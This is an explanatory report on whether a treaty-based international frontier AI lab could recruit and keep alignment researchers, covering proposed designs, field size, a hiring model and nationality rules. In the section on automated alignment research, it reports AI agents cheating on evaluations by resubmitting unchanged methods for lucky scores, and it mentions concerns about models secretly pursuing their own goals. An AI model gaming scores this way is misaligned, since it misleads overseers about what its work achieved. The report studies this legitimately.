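# Recruiting and keeping top alignment researchers in an international frontier AI project

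## What a treaty-based AI laboratory would be and why staffing it is in doubt

A treaty-based AI laboratory, or treaty lab, is a laboratory that several governments would set up by treaty to jointly develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. No treaty lab exists. Proponents usually have two precedents in mind: CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that 35 nations are building in France.

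Developers train a frontier AI model by having computers adjust its weights, an enormous list of numbers, until the model does well on a large body of text and tasks. They don't write the resulting behaviour by hand, and nobody can yet reliably determine it by inspecting the weights. Alignment research is the technical work of making these systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and of detecting when they do not. Some alignment researchers study what goes on inside a model, a field called interpretability. Others change how models learn, test them for dangerous abilities, or build systems to monitor models in use. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses the slightly wider term "technical AI safety research", which also covers work against deliberate misuse.

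The main employers of these researchers are companies that build frontier models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind; government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025); non-profit groups such as Redwood Research; and universities and academic institutes such as Mila in Montreal. The companies have one large advantage as places to work, which is that researchers there can study the companies' best models. Miles Brundage observes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that interpretability researchers elsewhere have to use openly available models, which are somewhat behind.

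Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, argues for pooling safety researchers, who are now scattered across projects. The best safety engineer in the world currently helps only one project, which may not be the one with the most capable model. A joint laboratory could put such people on the system that matters most. But they would be hard to recruit, partly because nearly everyone a treaty lab would want already has a job, often with access to the models they want to study.

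### Four designs

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most demanding design. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that outdoes people at most economically valuable work. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would outlaw all other training runs above a set amount of computation, and cloud companies would have to block them. The paper suggests a limit of 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. It proposes doing all the work at one secure site in a neutral country, such as Singapore.

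MAGIC's staff would first try to build provably safe versions of existing models. They would then add capability slowly and stop building whenever the proof of safety failed. Under this plan, almost every scientist there would be an alignment researcher of some kind, so a shortage of good ones would hurt MAGIC more than it would hurt an ordinary AI company.

The terms of employment would be severe. Scientists would have to pass strict background checks and live under "lifestyle monitoring". Hausenloy and colleagues compare this to nuclear facilities, where they say scientists' finances, psychological fitness and personal connections are scrutinized. Each group of staff would know only its own part of the project. Staff would sign secrecy agreements, which they could go to prison for breaking, and non-compete clauses would bar them from similar AI projects after they left. Selection would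 weigh expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and, as far as possible, international representation. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that secrecy on this scale can work, since the US military kept the project's nature hidden even though about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak.

Hausenloy and colleagues devote one sentence to why good researchers would accept these terms, saying that exclusive resources, cutting-edge research, reputation and funding would draw top talent from around the world. They note that CERN and ITER hold equipment that scientists cannot find elsewhere. The comparison is partly fair, since particle physicists go to CERN for its accelerator. But an alignment researcher at a leading company already has the equivalent of the accelerator, and will keep it until a ban takes it away. MAGIC's main attraction therefore depends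 on a worldwide prohibition that may come into force only after the lab has had to hire its first staff. The comparison also provides no evidence of how many scientists would put up with lifestyle monitoring to use such equipment.

The same paper concedes that a diversity of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one centre, and that researchers need not move to a single site, since much of the work can happen remotely. It also allows for a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs, with some loss of security and control. It does not address political feasibility.

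Ho and colleagues describe a much milder institution, an AI Safety Project that would do only safety research, on models obtained by agreement with the companies. They expect its international stature, computing power, engineering support and access to models to attract researchers, and they hope to bring in people who would not otherwise work on AI safety. Their main worry, unlike the one about MAGIC, is that the Project might do harm by hiring successfully. Safety researchers may do their best work close to the people building the models, and a company that loses them has less safety expertise when it needs it. One suggested remedy is dual appointments, in which researchers keep a company post.

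The other difficulty Ho and colleagues raise is model access. Companies may refuse to give outsiders deep access to a model, because anyone who has it might copy the weights or learn how to reproduce the model. People who design tests of a model's behaviour can often work through a remote connection that never exposes the weights. Interpretability researchers need the weights themselves, though perhaps not those of the newest model. A safety-only laboratory could therefore have enough evaluators but too few interpretability researchers, who would have better material at a company. This shortage is an inference from the access problem, and Ho and colleagues leave open whether such a project is the best use of scarce experts.

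*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European version. Its institution for "trustworthy" general-purpose AI would be founded by the states of the EU and the wider European Economic Area, joined by the UK, Switzerland and Canada. It would compete with private companies and have no monopoly. The estimated cost is €30–35 billion over three years, with about €25 billion for data centres and the remaining €5–10 billion for everything else, including staff. The proposal reserves at least a quarter of computing and staff spending for foundational research such as interpretability, so alignment researchers would be one group among several.

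Research would run on two tracks. Programme directors with wide freedom would fund networks of universities and companies across Europe, whose researchers could stay where they are. In-house teams would take on work that needs long collaboration or produces sensitive results. Research would also be divided into two security tiers, and the upper tier would almost always be in-house and largely closed to outsiders.

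Petropoulos and colleagues give more thought to hiring than the other designers do. They want freedom over recruitment and pay, and they warn against nationality requirements, citing EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, which voluntarily adopted restrictive hiring rules. In its report on 2023, the European Court of Auditors noted that EuroHPC had recruited only 21 additional people, for a total of 36. EuroHPC blamed a small administrative staff and the rarity of the specialists it needed. The episode therefore shows that a public technical body can fail to fill its posts, but not that nationality rules were the cause. Petropoulos and colleagues also report that the EU AI Office struggled to attract well-known leaders and technical staff, while the UK institute quickly overcame bureaucratic obstacles, so public employment alone does not determine whether a lab can recruit the people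 it needs.

In the fourth design, the project would pay one or more existing companies to do the development, with training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. William MacAskill proposes it in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) and calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. The founding members would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop frontier training outside the project unless the project approved it.

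MacAskill thinks an international project would help the United States recruit. Foreign researchers may grow nervous about helping to build AGI if one country would end up dominant, and some of the best American researchers may be reluctant to work for a government project. He argues that an international framework would reassure both groups and make them more willing to accept burdensome security rules. He also says that allies could threaten during the negotiations to forbid their citizens from working on AI projects based in the United States.

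Under this plan, the United States would hold 52% of the votes, and most decisions would need only a simple majority. The short list of major decisions, which need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, includes the choice of company but not rules on hiring or vetting. By default, then, the United States could set those rules alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents this limited foreign influence as the plan's great merit, because it makes American consent more likely and leaves less room for bureaucracy. But the same voting rules might lead a researcher who distrusts American government projects to regard this as one of them. Forethought describes the series as work in progress, most of it from a line of research it does not plan to continue.

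### The choices that decide the staffing problem

Only MAGIC is a treaty lab in every respect. The Safety Project would not build frontier systems and need not be intergovernmental. Petropoulos and colleagues prefer an existing EU legal form, the Joint Undertaking, because they think a new intergovernmental organisation would take too long to create. Intelsat for AGI would be founded by treaty but hire contractors. This section still groups the designs together because they give different answers to the same four questions: whether the laboratory has a monopoly, which states are members, how secret the work is, and who employs the researchers.

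| Design | Monopoly on frontier AI | States | Secrecy | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, from Hausenloy and colleagues | Yes, worldwide | Open to all; the US and China as possible champions | High throughout, with compartments | The consortium (implied) |
| AI Safety Project, from Ho and colleagues | No; safety research only | US and UK likely leaders, broad membership later | Publishes safety findings, restricts access to models | The Project, in part shared with companies |
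| CERN for AI, from Petropoulos and colleagues | No | EU and EEA, UK, Switzerland, Canada | Two tiers | Partner institutions, or the laboratory for in-house teams |
| Intelsat for AGI, from Forethought | Yes, for members; trade penalties press others to comply | Nine founders, others by invitation | Very strong information security | Contracted companies |

Whether the laboratory has a legal monopoly probably matters most. Without one, it must outbid companies that have large budgets and their own frontier models. A monopoly would remove much of that competition, though how much depends on where the legal limit on computation sits. The draft treaty in MacAskill's plan sets it at 10^27 operations, a thousand times MAGIC's figure, and both texts allow for revision. A low limit would make many researchers' present work illegal outside the laboratory. If the limit were high, they could carry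 on elsewhere with smaller models and would have less reason to join.

Membership determines who can apply and whom the security services will trust. Broad membership enlarges the pool of candidates but also brings in people from rival states, and Hausenloy and colleagues admit that inclusion may directly reduce security. They propose letting many states join the ban while only a few take part in the most advanced research. That would protect the laboratory's secrets but exclude nationals of most member states from its core work.

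Researchers' daily work would depend largely on how secret the project is and who employs them. In the European design, a researcher might stay at a university in Zurich and publish. At MAGIC, the same person might be unable to tell a colleague down the hall about their work. Under the Intelsat plan, they might keep their current company job and notice mainly the new security rules.

### Where the idea stands, and what is uncertain

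The idea has some official support in Europe, where Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has called for a CERN for AI, but the international debate of autumn 2026 is mostly about slowing or supervising the companies. According to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), about 400 scientists asked on 13 October for a body to set containment standards and record security incidents, a month after six American companies signed a voluntary White House accord. This body would oversee laboratories rather than run one. Miotti, a co-author of MAGIC, now campaigns for a ban, and *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act without waiting for another warning.

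Whatever the politics, it is unclear whether a treaty lab could attract the best alignment researchers and keep them. Some of the people it would need want governments to step in. Berliner Zeitung's *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz* reports that more than 1,300 employees of the largest AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to develop, with other states, tools for slowing AI development if necessary. Signing a statement is a much smaller commitment than accepting compartmentalised work and the threat of prison, so the number is weak evidence about who would apply. No treaty lab has advertised a post, so better evidence has to come from places that share some of its features: CERN and ITER, the United Nations, nuclear programmes, government AI institutes and the companies themselves.

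The other question is whether people who refuse to join, or who leave, might strengthen a clandestine project, meaning a hidden effort to develop frontier AI in violation of the treaty. Brundage takes this risk seriously. He would try dividing the technical secrets among groups, so that any one defector could take only a part, and he expects a strong lead in computing power to matter as well. But he describes this division as something to pilot, because it would strain the laboratory's culture and might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. Limiting what a leaver can take in this way also makes the laboratory a worse place to do research, which gives people a reason to leave.

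## Estimating how many researchers are needed and how much the best matter

Few people do technical alignment research full time, though the number depends on who is counted. An informal count from September 2025 came to about 620 people at 68 organisations. Its compiler searched for organisations focused on AI safety and estimated each one's technical staff from its website. The UK's AI Security Institute had the most, with 50. Anthropic and the non-profit Apart Research had 40 each, METR, which tests what models can do, had 31, Google DeepMind had 30 and OpenAI had 15. The total had been growing by about 21% a year.

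This count is probably too low. A member of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI put that group at about 18 rather than the 10 listed, and noted that the list left out many Chinese groups and academics who don't brand their work as AI safety. Conference papers also suggest an undercount. In 2026, two of the main machine learning conferences, ICLR and ICML, accepted about 1,000 papers on AI safety, based on a language model's reading of every title and abstract. Of the 954 papers with retrievable full texts, only 150 had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder.

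Counts inside the companies vary even more. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a column from March 2026, reports that the London firm Glass.ai found 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of them, about three times its figure in the 2025 count. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Its broad definition included temporary fellows and people who protect users' mental health, so many of the 373 are not alignment researchers. Yet OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, and none offered a better number.

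Beginners are plentiful. Training fellowships expect to turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, at least three times the size of the whole field in the 2025 count. Employers report a shortage of experienced researchers who can work without much supervision and can supervise others. Without enough of these researchers, employers can take on only a few of the beginners.

### How many a treaty lab would need

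Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends that a single project run by the US government have a separate team for each line of alignment research, because nobody knows which will succeed. Teams could merge if one direction looked especially promising. As an illustration, ten teams of ten would make 100 researchers, twice the largest staff in the 2025 count and about a sixth of everyone counted.

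A laboratory with a worldwide monopoly would need more researchers, since it would have to take over the safety work that companies do now. If Glass.ai's 373 is a rough guide to the size of that work, the laboratory would be trying to hire a large part of the field and could not be very selective. A laboratory competing with the companies could manage with fewer people if they were good enough.

### Whether a few people matter most

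Proposals for a treaty lab tend to talk about attracting top talent, which assumes that a few researchers matter far more than the rest. Scientific output is uneven. By Lotka's law, a rule of thumb about publishing, the number of authors who write n papers is roughly proportional to 1/n², so for every hundred authors with one paper there is about one with ten. But counting papers is a poor way to measure their importance, and doesn't separate talent from circumstances. A researcher with good colleagues and plenty of computing power will probably publish more than an equally able one without them.

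AI companies behave as if the differences between researchers were very large. In *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*, Mealha describes nine-figure pay discussions and estimates, without giving a method, that perhaps only a few hundred people can build frontier systems at scale. In 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, at around $32 billion, although it had no commercial product.

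The sums companies pay for top AI talent are weak evidence of how much better those people's research is, and weaker still for alignment research. The five people Mealha profiles are founders and executives as well as engineers, and much of their value comes from running organisations and attracting other researchers. Companies also want them mainly for building more capable systems, and may pay very large sums for a few months' lead over rivals.

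The recruiting effect does carry over to a treaty lab. If a respected alignment researcher brings ten colleagues, hiring that person is worth far more than their own research. If that person publicly refused to join, the refusal could hurt recruiting by a similar amount.

The opposing view is that able researchers are fairly interchangeable, and that their results depend mostly on colleagues, computing power and access to models. Access clearly matters, at least in interpretability. But someone still has to decide how to use these resources, and the shortage of supervisors suggests that few people can do this well. Most likely, a laboratory needs a small group of senior people to choose directions and train others, and beyond this group it gains more from improving working conditions than from a bidding war over individuals. No one has tested this directly in alignment research, though recent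 experiments with automated researchers are relevant.

### What automation changes

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of the company's Claude model worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one as a stand-in for humans supervising an AI system smarter than they are. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if the strong model reaches its full ability. Two human researchers spent seven days improving earlier methods and reached 0.23. The Claude copies reached 0.97 after five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

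The best method partly carried over to new tasks, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. But when Anthropic tried it on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, it produced no statistically significant improvement. The trial was simple and tested only one method, so it doesn't rule out success at that scale.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the second, broader experiment, in which agents worked to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. These included deception, giving in to users' false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the target model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program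 then scored the model on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

For each benchmark, the program computed the share of the distance between the untrained model and a perfect score that the method had closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

It combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues also excluded methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities and kept one further benchmark hidden from the agents. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model. On all ten failures, the top method also improved the hidden benchmark, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

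For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it. On three of the seven, no human idea both preserved general abilities and scored above zero.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The humans submitted an idea and never saw its results, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The winning automated method was also the best of roughly 150, so part of its lead is luck. The human participants averaged 2.5 years in the field and may not represent the strongest researchers. The study therefore can't show that agents beat the people a treaty lab would most want.

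The result weakens one argument for hiring experienced researchers, which is that they are needed to point research in the right direction. Thirty runs in which agents started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which they chose their own. But all the agents had read the same literature, presumably written mostly by human researchers, so the result applies only to new human guidance on problems the field has already studied.

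Both studies also bear on the dispute between talent and teams. The agents within each experiment were copies of one model, so ability was held fixed, and organisation still mattered a good deal. When Chen and colleagues stopped five agents from reading one another's results, the share of the distance closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though they ran each condition only once. In Anthropic's experiment, agents with different starting points did much better than agents left to converge on similar ideas, and a rigid workflow made results much worse. Human teams may differ.

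Some early evidence comes from a model close to commercial quality. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the unfinished version scored 65% on simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The result doesn't show that the model was nearly as well aligned overall, because Chen and colleagues chose the winning data using the same kind of test, which covers only the ten failures.

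If such results hold up, a laboratory would need fewer people to think of methods and try them out. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human participants received $150. Anthropic suggests that a large enough volume of ideas might make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth trying. By the same reasoning, the bottleneck will move to evaluation, where somebody must check that experiments measure the right thing and that the agents haven't cheated. Reviewers in the August study confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 automated attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score.

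In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute give the strongest reasons to expect human judgement to become scarcer. They describe the purpose of alignment research as supporting an estimate of how likely it is that the next model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Nobody can safely check that estimate by releasing the model and waiting, so someone has to decide how much a laboratory test reveals about behaviour in the world, and how to combine results that share the same assumptions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two tests each miss one dangerous model in ten. Both will miss one in a hundred if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they have the same flaw.

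Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect automated researchers' mistakes to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Agents also make strange mistakes, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. Copies of one model tend to make the same errors, and their arguments may eventually become too hard for any human to follow.

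These arguments are mostly about different tasks. The experiments succeeded where a good benchmark already existed, while Bowkis and colleagues are worried about judgements that have no such benchmark. A treaty lab should therefore expect to need fewer people who run experiments and proportionally more who design tests and weigh evidence. Those people may not need to be stars. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed and that researchers share biases. If they are right, a varied group of careful reviewers might do better than a few famous ones who trained together.

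### A simple hiring model

A rough formula helps to keep the obstacles to staffing apart:

yearly hires = candidates per year × share eligible by nationality × share who pass vetting and wait for it × share who accept the terms

The candidates are people good enough for the job whom the laboratory could approach in a given year. Staff numbers settle when as many people leave each year as arrive. If a fixed fraction of the staff quits each year, that happens at:

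steady staff = yearly hires / yearly quit rate

Take some invented round numbers. The laboratory finds 200 suitable candidates a year. Half are eligible, half of those get through vetting, and a fifth of the remainder accept:

200 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 hires a year

The laboratory would eventually have 10 / 0.1 = 100 researchers if 10% quit each year, and 50 if 20% did.

If the laboratory starts with no researchers and loses a tenth of its existing staff each year, it would have only about 41 researchers after its fifth round of hiring. Doubling the quit rate would reduce that to 34, while halving the share of candidates who accept offers would reduce it to about 20. So for a young laboratory, getting people to accept matters more than keeping them, unless it can begin by taking over whole teams.

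Real quit rates can be far above 20%. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports a former researcher's claim that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. If a treaty lab lost half its researchers every year, the headcount in the example would settle at 20.

The shares are not independent, so multiplying separately measured averages can give badly wrong answers. Suppose half of all candidates are ineligible by nationality and half would fail vetting. Half the pool passes both steps if these are the same people, but nobody does if they are different people. Each share therefore has to be measured among those who passed the previous steps. Harsh terms can also both lower the share who accept and raise the quit rate.

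The formula gives only the number of hires, and the best candidates may behave differently from the average. They have better job options elsewhere and less reason to wait months for a security decision. Suppose 20 of the 200 candidates are senior enough to lead a team, and only 5% of these who clear the earlier steps accept. With the other shares unchanged, the laboratory would hire one of them every four years, even while it filled its other posts on schedule.

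## Counting what nationality rules would exclude

The hiring formula includes the share of candidates who are eligible by nationality, which the worked example assumed to be half. Data on where AI researchers come from suggest that a strict nationality rule could exclude about half of a treaty lab's candidates, and possibly more. But nearly all of these data record where people studied rather than their citizenship, which would determine their eligibility.

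### Where elite AI researchers come from

The most useful sample comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference that accepts about a fifth of submissions. The Paulson Institute, which promotes ties between the United States and China, recorded where 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 conference had earned their first degrees, attended graduate school and found work. About 29% had first degrees from China, 20% from the United States and 17% from Europe. In 2019, however, 59% worked at US institutions and only 11% at Chinese ones.

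Of the 675, 100 had first degrees from China and worked at US institutions. Six years later, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*) found 87 of them still at US institutions, 10 at Chinese ones and 3 elsewhere. Among those still at US institutions, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and 6 were finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research. The group stayed at nearly the historical rate for Chinese doctoral students, about 90%, despite visa delays, espionage prosecutions and pandemic travel bans.

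This follow-up covers only researchers who had already reached the United States by 2019, and fewer now appear to be moving there. At NeurIPS 2022, people with Chinese first degrees were nearly half of the authors sampled, and Chinese institutions' share had risen to 28%. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites an *Economist* analysis in which half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS 2025 had begun their careers in China. Nearly 70% of those with a Chinese first degree were still in China, compared with 37% in the 2019 sample. The two analyses may count people differently, but the gap is probably too large for that to be the only cause.

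American employers still depend heavily on the people who do come. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites a Paulson Institute finding that 38% of top AI researchers at US organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities, up from 27% in 2019. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, it named 11 researchers who were joining. All were immigrants educated abroad, and seven were born in China, according to Metz and Tan's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*.

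Other Chinese researchers have never worked abroad. Johnston and Zegart of the Hoover Institution (2026) traced the 356 researchers who wrote seven papers at DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models come close to the best American ones. They found affiliations for 271 of the researchers, and 145 of these (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had been affiliated with a US institution at some point, and most of them were now in China.

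Johnston and Zegart started from a Chinese company's papers, so their sample contains many returnees and few of the people who stayed in America. It can't provide a return rate, and so doesn't contradict Sheehan and Zhuang's finding that few people return. It does suggest that a treaty lab without Chinese members would have little chance of hiring a large group of able researchers, who live in China, have never had a foreign employer and are mostly Chinese nationals.

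### Why these figures are poor proxies

Sheehan and Zhuang call the country of a first degree a "rough proxy" for country of origin, and it is a rougher one for citizenship. Someone who left Beijing for a doctorate in 2005 may have been an American citizen for years, and an Indian citizen who went to college in Boston counts as American in these data. Many people also hold two nationalities, and whether a lab would accept them depends on how the rule treats dual citizens.

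Actual citizenship data exist for new graduates. The Biden White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that people without US citizenship made up nearly half of AI-relevant doctoral graduates from US institutions. This is the better number for a lab that hires straight out of graduate school. It is less useful for senior staff, because some of these graduates leave the country, others become citizens, and many senior researchers earned their doctorates abroad.

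Counts of papers by institution are even worse. Ling's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* attributes about 44% of the contribution from the top 50 institutions at ICLR 2026 to mainland China and about 32% to the United States. A Chinese citizen at Stanford adds to the American share, so these figures show very little about who would be eligible for a job.

Conference authors also differ from alignment researchers. The analysis Ling describes covered more than 5,000 ICLR papers, about five times the number of AI safety papers at ICLR and ICML combined that year. Most of the ICLR papers are about other subjects, such as computer vision and learning theory. And much of the relevant work inside companies is never presented at a conference. Yao Shunyu, a physicist who has worked at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, says that people in core research no longer write papers (Yao 2025, *My infant year as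 an AI researcher*).

Nobody appears to have counted alignment researchers by citizenship. The closest figure comes from a recruiting announcement, *Apply to MATS 9.0*, for a training programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors. The programme accepts all nationalities, and the announcement describes about half of its scholars as "international" without defining the word. If the word means people who are not US citizens, a rule admitting only Americans would exclude about half of this group, a share similar to that among new doctoral graduates.

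The number of Chinese alignment researchers is harder to estimate. The best-known employers and training programmes are in the United States and Britain, so the Chinese share may be lower than at NeurIPS. But the 2025 count of the field left out many Chinese groups, so a low share could partly reflect who did the counting. A rule aimed at China might therefore exclude fewer people from an alignment team than from a team of general AI engineers, though this is a guess.

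### Two rules, worked through

Suppose a treaty lab is in the United States and recruits from people already working at US institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang break down this group in 2019 by country of first degree, and the second-to-last row of the table is 100 minus the sum of their figures. The first rule admits only nationals of the host state, here the United States. The second admits nationals of the nine founding states in MacAskill's plan, which include three European countries but neither China nor India.

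| First degree | Share at US institutions, 2019 | US nationals only | Nine founding states |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31% | In | In |
| China | 27% | Out | Out |
| India | 11% | Out | Out |
| Europe | 11% | Out | Some in |
| Elsewhere | 20% | Out | Some in |
| **Total excluded** | | **69%** | **38% to 69%** |

The wide range for the nine-state rule comes from the two mixed rows. If everyone in them came from a founding state, the rule would exclude only the 38% with Chinese or Indian first degrees. If nobody did, it would exclude as many people as the rule for US nationals. If half of each row did, it would exclude about 54%.

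MacAskill doesn't propose either rule. His Forethought plan invites China, the EU and Taiwan (under the name Chinese Taipei) to join as non-founding members, and leaves Taiwan out of the founders partly to make Chinese participation more likely. But his draft treaty promises members profits, influence and the right to buy advanced chips, not jobs, so the lab could refuse to hire citizens of a state that had joined and paid its share.

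To turn the table into citizenship figures, one would need to know two more numbers. Let f be the share of US-educated researchers who are not US citizens, and n the share of foreign-educated researchers who have become US citizens. Out of 100 researchers, the number eligible under the rule for US nationals is then:

eligible = 31 × (1 − f) + 69 × n

To illustrate with invented values, suppose f is 10%. If n is also 10%, about 35 researchers are eligible and the rule excludes 65, but if n is 50%, about 62 are eligible and it excludes 38. The error in the proxy could therefore be nearly as large as the difference between the two rules. The true figure is probably well below 69%, at least among senior people, because those who have been in the United States for ten or fifteen years have had time to naturalise. Naturalisation could also push the exclusion under the nine-state rule below 38%,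 since researchers from China and India can become American or Canadian citizens.

If the earlier hiring example used the table's uncorrected shares instead of the assumed half, the lab would hire about 6 researchers a year under the rule for US nationals and between 6 and 12 under the nine-state rule. If a tenth of the staff quit each year, the lab would level off at about 62 researchers under the first rule and at most about 124 under the second.

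The gain from a wider nationality rule may be smaller than this, because some of the people it admits could still fail background checks. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) warns that it might be impossible to complete these checks on a large fraction of the people a secret national AI project would want, since by some measures nearly half of top researchers come from China. If the security services would turn these people down anyway, dropping a formal rule against their nationality would bring few of them back.

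The example also understates how many researchers a host-nationals rule would exclude, because it counts only people who already work in the host state. A lab limited to people with American first degrees would exclude 80% of the researchers in the whole NeurIPS sample for 2019, and one limited to Europeans would exclude 83%. If the lab were in a neutral country such as Singapore, as MAGIC's designers imagine, the rule would leave almost nobody to hire.

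### Eligible researchers who stay away

A lab with no nationality rules can still lose people who expect it to treat them as suspects. The best evidence comes from the China Initiative, which the US Department of Justice began in 2018. The programme led to more than 20 court cases against scientists of Chinese descent, on charges that their contacts with colleagues in China had helped to transfer sensitive technology. Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome* reports that most of the cases ended in not-guilty verdicts or hung juries. The department closed the programme in early 2022, citing perceptions that it unfairly painted people of Chinese origin as disloyal.

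*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used the affiliations listed on more than 2.3 million scientific papers to track who had left the United States, and surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent who held tenured or tenure-track posts at US universities. According to a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies China's economy, departures rose by 75% after the programme began, and two-thirds of those who moved went to China. The summary also reports that 61% of the scientists surveyed had considered leaving the United States and 45% were avoiding applying for federal grants.

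Some of the rise in departures may have had other causes, such as the pandemic and better jobs in China. Thinking about leaving is also much more common than leaving, as the 87 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up suggest. The 45% is the most relevant figure for a treaty lab, because these scientists had stayed in the country but were avoiding the government, and the lab would be a government employer with far more intrusive rules than a grant agency. If 45% of the researchers with Chinese first degrees in the table stayed away for the same reason, the lab would lose another 12 in every 100 researchers even with no nationality rule. The true number could be lower, since a lab with the best models offers more than a grant does, or higher, since applicants would expose their whole private lives to investigation.

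Public statements can matter as well as prosecutions. Yao, the physicist, joined Anthropic in October 2024 and left for Google DeepMind in September 2025. He attributes about 40% of his decision to the company's "anti-china statements", in particular a public announcement that called China an "adversarial nation". His other reasons were more complicated, and he says he can't disclose most of them because they involve internal information. He thinks most people at Anthropic would disagree with the statement, but says he saw no way to stay.

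Caixin Global's *Tencent bets its AI future on 28-year-old from OpenAI* (2026) reports that a second researcher named Yao Shunyu, who also goes by Vinces, left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent in December 2025. Only the first Yao, a physicist, gave American statements about China as a reason for moving.

The physicist's case is one person's account, and he went to another American-owned company, so he was evidently still willing to work on frontier AI in the West. But a treaty lab might find it harder than a company to avoid offending people in this way. If the founding states justify the project as a way to stay ahead of China, that purpose will appear in speeches, parliamentary debates and perhaps the treaty itself. Chinese-born researchers who dislike one company's announcement can move to a competitor, but if the lab had a monopoly, some of them might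 go to China or leave the field.

The lab's location would also affect who is willing to join. Metz and Tan report that many Chinese researchers in the United States avoid foreign travel because they fear that American officials won't let them back in. These researchers would have to take that risk to join a lab in Geneva or Singapore, and some may have a family and a mortgage in California.

### Governments that keep their researchers at home

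Researchers' home countries can exclude people too. For years China has restricted foreign travel by prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state companies. In 2026 it extended the practice to private AI companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, the people affected need official approval before going abroad, and the authorities choose them by their importance to the country, not simply by rank or employer. It isn't clear how many people are affected.

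By September, spouses, children and other direct relatives of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Separate rules took effect on 15 September. They allow exit bans on people suspected of breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may threaten "industrial or technological security", according to the state newspaper China Daily, as quoted in *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026).

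The number of people the new rules could reach depends on what counts as a controlled export. China has since proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes controls on model weights and source code above certain performance thresholds, with an exemption for open-source technology and published research. If the proposal passes, an engineer who took unpublished methods from a leading Chinese company to a foreign laboratory might fall under both sets of rules. This is an inference from the two texts, as no such case has been reported.

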